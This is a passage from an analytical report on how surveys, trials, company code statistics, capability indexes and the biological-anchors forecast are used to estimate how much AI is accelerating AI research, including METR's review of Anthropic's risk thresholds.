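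The sample may add to the bias. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. But the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak support for the reported gains, because answers varied enormously and most of the benefit of faster work goes to employers.

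If people still overestimated their speed by half, as in the first trial, an answer of 2 would mean a true gain of about 1.3, and an answer of 4 would mean about 2.7. Nobody knows whether that correction is right for current tools. The first trial involved 16 people, many of whom were new to Cursor, and the second had problems that kept it from resolving the question.

### The survey in Anthropic's February risk report

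Staff surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) finds that the survey provides little evidence about the risk.

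METR's most serious criticism of the survey's design is that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The results would have looked the same whether all the respondents put the chance at 40%, which would be alarming, or at 1%. METR recommends adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey also sampled only 16 people. Its opening described it as a main input for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the table with the central question asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" soon. METR thinks this wording could have nudged employees towards understating the model's abilities.

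Five of the 16 participants at first chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the other 11. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but METR had received only summaries of the conversations.

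METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research during months of public use. In April, Anthropic published a similar survey about Claude Mythos Preview. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations this time, but suspected that they would lower these numbers.

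### A company that doubled its code submissions

Counts of output don't depend on people's beliefs, which can be mistaken, but they don't measure what the output is worth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The target was based on merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review. By April 2026, the average number of submissions per active programmer had risen 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

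To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after the programmer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. The result was a 1.46-fold gain. This misses any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as automatic code review, so they put AI's effect on the company's output between about 1.5- and 2.09-fold. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because programmers chose when and how much to use AI. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adopting AI of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

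The share of submissions that programmers later reversed did not rise, but reversals mostly reflect faults that someone notices quickly. Meanwhile, the share of submissions that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from 39% to 21%. Problems that make code harder to maintain could therefore build up without showing in these data.

He and colleagues also checked whether staff had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. This is unlikely, because the median submission grew from 35 lines to 61. But longer submissions don't necessarily contain more useful work. In METR's first trial, according to Kwa, ten programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI.

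Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant. This pattern fits METR's finding that AI slowed work on mature projects. He et al. regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it.

### From code to finished software

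In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages of production for more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with programmers who seemed not to use AI at the time would have been unreliable, since many of those programmers may have used it privately.

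The table gives estimates of programmers' output relative to working without AI, after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone. A commit is a small recorded change to the code, and a release is a version packaged for others to use.

| Measure of output | With all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
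| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same study can therefore yield headline figures of both 180% and 30% more output. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person is in lines of code, the measure on which Demirer and colleagues found by far the largest gain.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, so in their model even unlimited code would produce only a limited gain in finished software. They also find more new apps on the main app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps in the three months after release.

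The number of releases may understate the gain, because each one can contain more improvements than before. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, including AI research tools. But *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) also found a small gain. It used a classifier to identify AI-written code in the work of 160,097 programmers and estimated that AI had raised their output by 3.6%. That figure averages light and heavy users at a time when AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, so it is weak evidence about people who rely on agents for most of their code.

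### What the results imply for AI research

METR's randomised trials give the strongest evidence about cause and effect, but neither covered research at an AI company. A company could run its own trial with fixed tasks, such as reproducing a known result or making a small training run faster. This would measure how much time AI saves on those tasks, but not whether AI leads researchers to choose better experiments or how much of the saved time they lose waiting for compute.

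The studies of programmers' output make it likely that AI also increases useful results in AI research by less than it increases code, because the later stages of that research need human judgement. The size of the gap could be quite different, since an open-source programmer may be short of reviewers, whereas an AI researcher may be short of compute for experiments. AI companies can also track training efficiency, which is a better final measure than the number of releases. If code output rose eightfold while efficiency improved no faster than before, the extra code would have added little to progress.

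Surveys can collect AI researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and they can cover planning and analysis as well as coding. Anthropic's poll is good evidence that its researchers find AI very useful, but not that their work has become four times as valuable. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and giving priority to managers or productivity specialists over the researchers themselves. It also recommends surveying the same people repeatedly to compare their forecasts with what they later report. To give respondents a reason to think harder about their answers, METR proposes offering them money to give up AI for a month and then actually taking it away from some of them.

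Better surveys and trials would still leave out part of AI's contribution, because they measure how much AI helps a person. AI agents increasingly do research with little human involvement, and METR notes that individual uplift doesn't capture this work or the gains from reorganising a company around it.

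## Figures from inside AI companies

AI companies have records that outside researchers lack, including how much code their staff produce, how their unreleased models score and how they divide their compute. These records could capture what surveys and trials miss, such as research that AI agents do largely on their own. Companies have published few of them, and drawing conclusions about the pace of AI progress from those few takes several steps, some of which are disputed.

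### Eight times as much code

The most quoted internal figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the article uses 2021–2025 as the baseline. Kwa uses 2021–2024, when output per person was flat, and puts output at 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, so an eightfold rise from it would be a larger increase.

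Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If AI tools lead sales staff to write an occasional program, those staff are counted too and probably lower the average. If occasional contributors stop coding, the average rises even though nobody has become more productive. Kwa thinks the second effect is unlikely to matter much.

Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. This share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, because it would be the same whether AI added to what people wrote or replaced it. But readers can use it to roughly check the eightfold rise. If total output is eight times the old level and people write 20% of it, they write 1.6 times as much by hand as they used to, which is hard to believe. For handwritten code to have fallen, Claude's share must be above 87.5%. So the true share is probably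 well above 80%, unless the two figures count code differently.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa's conversion of the eightfold rise into an uplift of about 2.8 rests on a Cobb-Douglas function for a researcher's output:

*Y* = *q*ₙ^β × *q*ₒ^(1−β)

Here *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa holds *q*ₒ constant and sets β to one half, which gives 8^0.5.

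This function sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work to 1. Kwa also tried other values.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute, researchers respond to faster coding by spending much less time on it. They can then produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding 23 times faster, and they gain a lot from the time this frees. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day on it, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when output rises about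 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The same eightfold rise gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before they had coding agents.

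### Verbose and low-value code

The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa considers several ways this could be wrong.

AI may speed up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. When Kwa models the two separately on that assumption, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also write more lines of code than a person would for the same task. METR's first trial suggests 1.83 times as many, though the interval is wide and the models were much older. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1, again allowing for low-stakes code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the increase since late 2025. Output per person has more than tripled since then, but AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by that point, and newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they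 replaced.

Some of the new code may do things nobody needed much. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, work that it says would not otherwise have happened. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid for four years of work to get them, so they can't count as four years of research. A commenter on Kwa's post described a similar pattern in product development, where a team now tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

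Finally, people may write more code because they enjoy working with AI, even when doing something else would advance the research more. Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly.

The figure may also be too low, because the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.8. Kwa's final estimate of about 2.5 is a reasonable reading of the record, but it depends on an assumed time share and a guess about wordiness.

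### Tests of research skill

Code output says little about whether AI can choose good experiments. Anthropic has published two internal tests that come closer to research.

In one test, a model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The 52 is the speed-up of one program, so it isn't comparable with a 52-fold speed-up of research. A given program also becomes harder to improve as the waste in it disappears, and experts have already worked on real training code for years.

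The other test measures research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, and says the test isn't a fair contest between people and models. The test therefore measures progress between models, and a score above 50% doesn't mean Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

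### How much uplift would double the pace

Estimating the pace of AI progress from researcher uplift also requires accounting for the compute that experiments need and for growth in training compute, which improves models even without new discoveries.

Kwa's figure of 3.5 is the uplift needed to double the pace of software progress. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, it is 2^(1/0.55). Greenblatt's own estimate, in the Redwood Research post, is the uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress as a whole. It assumes that software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and growth in training compute for one-third. For the total to double, software must advance 2.5 times as fast, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. That requires an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

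Cotra's range of 4 to 9 also includes both steps, with equal weights for labour and experimental compute. It starts from a required software speed-up of 2 to 3 times. Cotra widened this from an earlier range of 2.5 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it comes from AI. The higher figure of about 10 allows for easy discoveries running out sooner. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain the new pace.

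| Estimate | Uplift needed to double the pace | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, with Greenblatt's exponents | 3.5 times | Labour exponent 0.55; growth in training compute left out |
| Greenblatt | 5.3 times | Labour exponent 0.55; a third of progress comes from training compute |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood Research | about 8 times | A fuller version of the same approach, with other constants |
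| Cotra, at the start of the acceleration | 4 to 9 times | Labour exponent 0.5; software must advance 2 to 3 times as fast |
| Cotra, by November 2026 | about 10 times | As above, after months of faster progress |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 times | Not published |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it arrived at its 40-fold figure, which is ten times the gain its staff reported. In Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast. For progress only to double, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which would make compute for experiments matter three times as much as researchers. The Redwood post suggests that Anthropic may instead have regarded its survey as a loose impression and expected the survey figure to reach 40 by the time progress doubled.

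An exponent of 0.25 is low but not absurd. Greenblatt considers 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the required uplift falls from 21 to 3.7 across that range. It would be 16 if the exponent were the labour share of about a third that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's spending. Most of the disagreement in the table could therefore come from a single exponent that nobody has measured well.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this lines up surprisingly well with the tenfold estimate, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula that can give anything from 4 to 20 would have agreed with many poll results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

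Greenblatt's two steps can also convert the code figures into an overall pace.

| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher uplift | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Code output can therefore rise eightfold while overall progress becomes only 50% faster, even before correcting for wordy or low-value code.

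### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

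In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR calls its access to Anthropic's internal information unprecedented. The access covered measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

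The unreleased models matter because the public sees only part of the trend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that Anthropic did not intend to release. METR could date such models by the day most employees first got to use them. Mowshowitz writes that one could still argue from the released models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but that reading no longer fits well once the internal models are included.

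METR mainly used Anthropic's capability index, comparing its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa explains that the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around METR's ratio of 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data don't single out 1.9 as clearly as the interval suggests.

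METR found a lower ratio of 1.4 with models from all developers, and it gives two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores could be the better guide. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the change look larger than it is. The best models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

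METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less confident in its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which it describes as a guess. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

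AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions. METR's finding is mainly about AI that helps people. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them.

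### Where the trend bends

Anthropic's own data from April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview, show that an estimate of this kind depends heavily on the date the analyst chooses for the change in trend.

| Model at which the trend changes | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

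The earlier rate is almost the same in both rows, so nearly all of the difference comes from the second part of the line. Moving the break from November to February shortens that part from more than four months to two, so Mythos Preview's unusually high score largely determines its slope. Depending on the break date, someone could have used the same models and scores to report that Anthropic was progressing more than four times as fast as before, or not quite twice as fast.

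Two months were too few to tell a lasting change from a single step, as the next release showed. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, whereas Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and did not advance the frontier, so its score did not refute the acceleration. But the earlier jump could also have come from one unusually large model.

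Later estimates were closer together. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 from a similar document for a Haiku model, and then METR's 1.9. The last increase came from adding recent internal models to the data. METR places the break in October 2025, with a full year of observations after it, so its ratio depends much less on any one model than the 4.28 figure did.

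### The August risk report and the threshold of 2

Whether the ratio is slightly above or below 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that value. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's position was that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

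METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

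It is accurate to describe 1.97 as "less than two", meaning the company hasn't crossed its threshold, or as "roughly two", which shows how close it is. Given the uncertainty, "roughly two" is far more informative. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 was much wider than the gap of 0.03, and no available measurement could establish which side of 2 the true value was on. If we treat that interval as a probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. A reader told only that the company hasn't reached 2 would probably guess a much lower chance.

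METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its May review of the February report, METR had objected that Anthropic mainly considered fully automated research and missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before then.

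Whether the threshold has been met also depends on its exact wording. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was well short of a doubling attributable to AI. If AI alone must double the pace, METR's central figures fall short, since they imply that AI has multiplied it by only about 1.7. Under the policy in force since July, AI only has to be a plausible cause, so a doubling could be enough even if part of it came from hiring. A slow period in the baseline would also make the threshold too easy to reach.

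Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, the company had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But the announcement is not a new measurement, so it does not confirm METR's estimate.

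### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

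About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI could have written most of the code in those changes, since a person can contribute by giving instructions and correcting the result. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% isn't comparable because it describes who wrote the code, not whether a person was involved, so two companies with the same working habits could report these different figures.

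The two companies' results may both be right. Anthropic could have sped up more than its competitors, which would also help to explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. The results could also differ because each company chooses the benchmarks in its own index. Google DeepMind's result counts against inferring faster progress simply from the share of code that AI writes, because a company can let AI write most of its code and see no change in its trend.

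The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This need not contradict the October report, because AI could contribute a great deal without raising the overall pace if discoveries are getting harder. Things may also have changed between October and late November. More frequent releases would not show that progress had sped up, because a company can release the same improvement in smaller steps. Kavukcuoglu gave no figures, so the October report remains the better evidence about Google DeepMind's pace, at least up to that month.

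### Conclusions without their evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to say when this affected its findings. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic says the redacted information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a plausible reason for the redactions, and people worried about a fast takeoff have some cause to accept it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. They also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material would have helped a competitor.

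Readers can treat METR's conclusion as testimony from informed people who have seen the records, which is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess but weaker than a result others can check. It is more credible because METR kept control of its conclusions and published some that were awkward for Anthropic. However, the team wasn't unanimous, and METR admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

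METR had already considered the redacted evidence when it settled on a factor of about 2 and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. A reader who raises that estimate because of the redactions counts the same evidence twice. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, but this may be true only of METR's confidence that progress has accelerated, not of the size of the factor. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the argument.

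The redactions matter most for judging what caused the acceleration. Anyone can compare the published 1.9 with the public indexes, but Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted. A forecast also depends on that attribution, because if hiring or a slow baseline explains most of the acceleration, there is little reason to expect it to compound.

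### Records that companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* calls for records that would answer several of these questions. Kwa's estimate depends most on the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI, which time records would show. The current share would also show how well code substitutes for other work, because Kwa's model predicts that it is 17% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 83% if the elasticity is 2.

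Knowing the share of the research budget spent on capital, which in AI research is mostly compute, would help estimate the exponents, as it did in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI. The exponents largely determine whether a doubling requires an uplift of 4 or 20. If the share spent on compute rose while AI took over more of the work, that would be a sign of automation, since companies would be paying for machines to do what they used to pay people to do.

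A third proposal is for companies to publish how they divide their compute between capabilities and safety work each year. During METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of this split before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Competitors would learn far less about training methods from a yearly percentage than from the material Anthropic redacted, so the risk of helping them is a weaker reason to withhold it. They would learn even less from figures on researchers' time, which a company could collect with a short quarterly survey.

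## Analogies with brains and economic history, and expert judgement

Test scores and company records cover only existing AI systems. So to estimate how much computation a system would need to match people at everything, or how fast the world economy might grow afterwards, authors borrow figures from neuroscience and economic history, or ask experts for a probability. Most of these figures are based more on judgement than on measurement.

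### The brain's computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

The method Carlsmith trusts most counts events in the brain. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second. This makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each event, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the range Carlsmith finds plausible. Neuroscientists have roughly measured the number of synapses and their firing rates. The number of operations per event is a judgement about how much biological detail matters, and it accounts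 for half of the range on a logarithmic scale.

Another method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina. Carlsmith gives it less weight, because the retina may not be typical and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex computes. A third method uses the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum of energy per operation to set an upper limit. A fourth, which Carlsmith hardly explores, starts from how much information the brain's parts exchange.

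Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the task, and puts the chance that it requires more than 10²¹, a million times as much, below 10%. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates.

Even an exact figure for the brain's computing power would not be enough to predict when AI will match people. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them reached Carlsmith's central figure, yet no AI system that year came close to matching a person. The missing part was the software, which in modern AI comes from training.

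### From a brain to a training run

Training a model takes far more computation than using the finished model, because it requires running the model an enormous number of times. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation training would take. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Both reports came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

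For models that resemble today's neural networks, Cotra used this formula:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* *P*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per second of experience, and *P* is its number of parameters, the values adjusted in training. *H* is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether an action worked. *K* *P*^α is the number of such trials the model needs, which grows with its size. Cotra set *F* at about 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the brain, because she thought the networks of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than brains. *P* was about 3 × 10¹⁴. Depending on *H*, the central estimate for training ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. Training the game-playing system AlphaStar, one of the larger runs of the time, had taken about 10²³.

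Cotra then considered other analogies and gave each a probability of being the right guide.

| Analogy | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network about as powerful as a brain, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
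| Medium horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None | Even more computation than evolution | 10% |

The weighted mixture gave a probability distribution for the computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. To turn it into dates, Cotra forecast how fast spending, chip prices and training efficiency would change. If even the estimate from the evolution analogy was too low, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

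### Measured and judged inputs

Some of the inputs came from data. Existing networks perform between about 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and experiments had shown how much more training data larger models need. But Cotra had to extrapolate those experimental results to a model with more than a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3, then the largest well-known language model.

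The horizon length was a judgement. Cotra called it the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. That range accounts for nearly all of the difference between 10³¹ and 10³⁸.

The weights were also judgements, and Cotra explained how much they could vary. Cotra put 10% on "none" but thought someone could defend 25%. Cotra put 80% on the compute in the long-horizon estimate, or less, being enough, but could see how someone would say a third. Cotra also lowered the probability of compute requirements that companies could already afford, reasoning that if one of them were right, somebody would already have built such a system and profited from it.

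A weakness in the comparison between brains and algorithms attracted little notice until 2026. In *Open Thread 422*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, passes on a point by the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra's estimate of how far AI lagged behind the brain drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later. (The comment cites a gap of about 300-fold, whereas Cotra's calculation of training requirements uses tenfold. The objection applies to either number.)

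### How the forecast fared

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), finds that the approach held up well but the date no longer seems plausible. More compute did drive progress, as Cotra's report assumed. The worst error was Cotra's estimate that training efficiency would grow about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated 200%, which means efficiency was tripling each year.

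Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need. Alexander argues that image recognition at the 2012 standard was instead an easy task with little room left for improvement, and that progress at the frontier was faster. Measured in doublings, about a third of the error came from Cotra's adjustment and the rest from the paper. Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

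A rough calculation shows how much the error mattered. Alexander estimates that 2020's models were about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion, short of the goal. The table gives the time needed to close that gap at constant growth.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold, as expected in 2020 | 32 | 2052 |
| 5.5-fold, with only training efficiency corrected | 16 | 2036 |
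| 10.7-fold, with all of Epoch AI's figures | 12 | 2032 |
| 36-fold, with efficiency growing tenfold a year | 8 | 2028 |

The first row is close to Cotra's published median, so the simple version is a reasonable approximation. (In one sentence Alexander gives the expected growth as 3.6-fold, but the post's table has about 2.4-fold, and 3.6 is the recent growth of physical compute alone.) Training efficiency accounts for somewhat more than half of the total error. The rest came from smaller errors in physical compute, all in the same direction, including the omission of longer training runs.

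The last row uses Epoch AI's newer best guess for training efficiency. Published estimates still range from less than twofold to tenfold a year, so the date remains uncertain even after correcting this parameter.

Alexander also cites John Crox's recalculation of a later model by Davidson, which added AI's help with research to Cotra's framework. Using newer numbers moves the model's date from about 2040 to 2030. Faster growth in compute and efficiency accounts for only part of that change, bringing the date to late 2034. Most of the rest comes from another judgement, Crox's estimate that the AI of 2024 could already automate a few per cent of AI research.

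A parameter that got little attention moved the date by about 16 years, but Cotra's weights made little difference. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest analogies roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result. Much of the report's apparent complexity therefore had little effect on its conclusion.

Under the model, dates as early as the median forecast of 2026 had less than a 10% chance. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised it for treating efficiency growth and chip prices as fixed numbers instead of uncertain ones. Using a range for each would have widened the forecast and shown which of them mattered.

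Nobody has yet built the AI that Cotra was forecasting, so Alexander can only compare the date with newer forecasts. But the growth rates were for 2020 to 2025, so later measurements could show that they were too low.

### Growth phases in economic history

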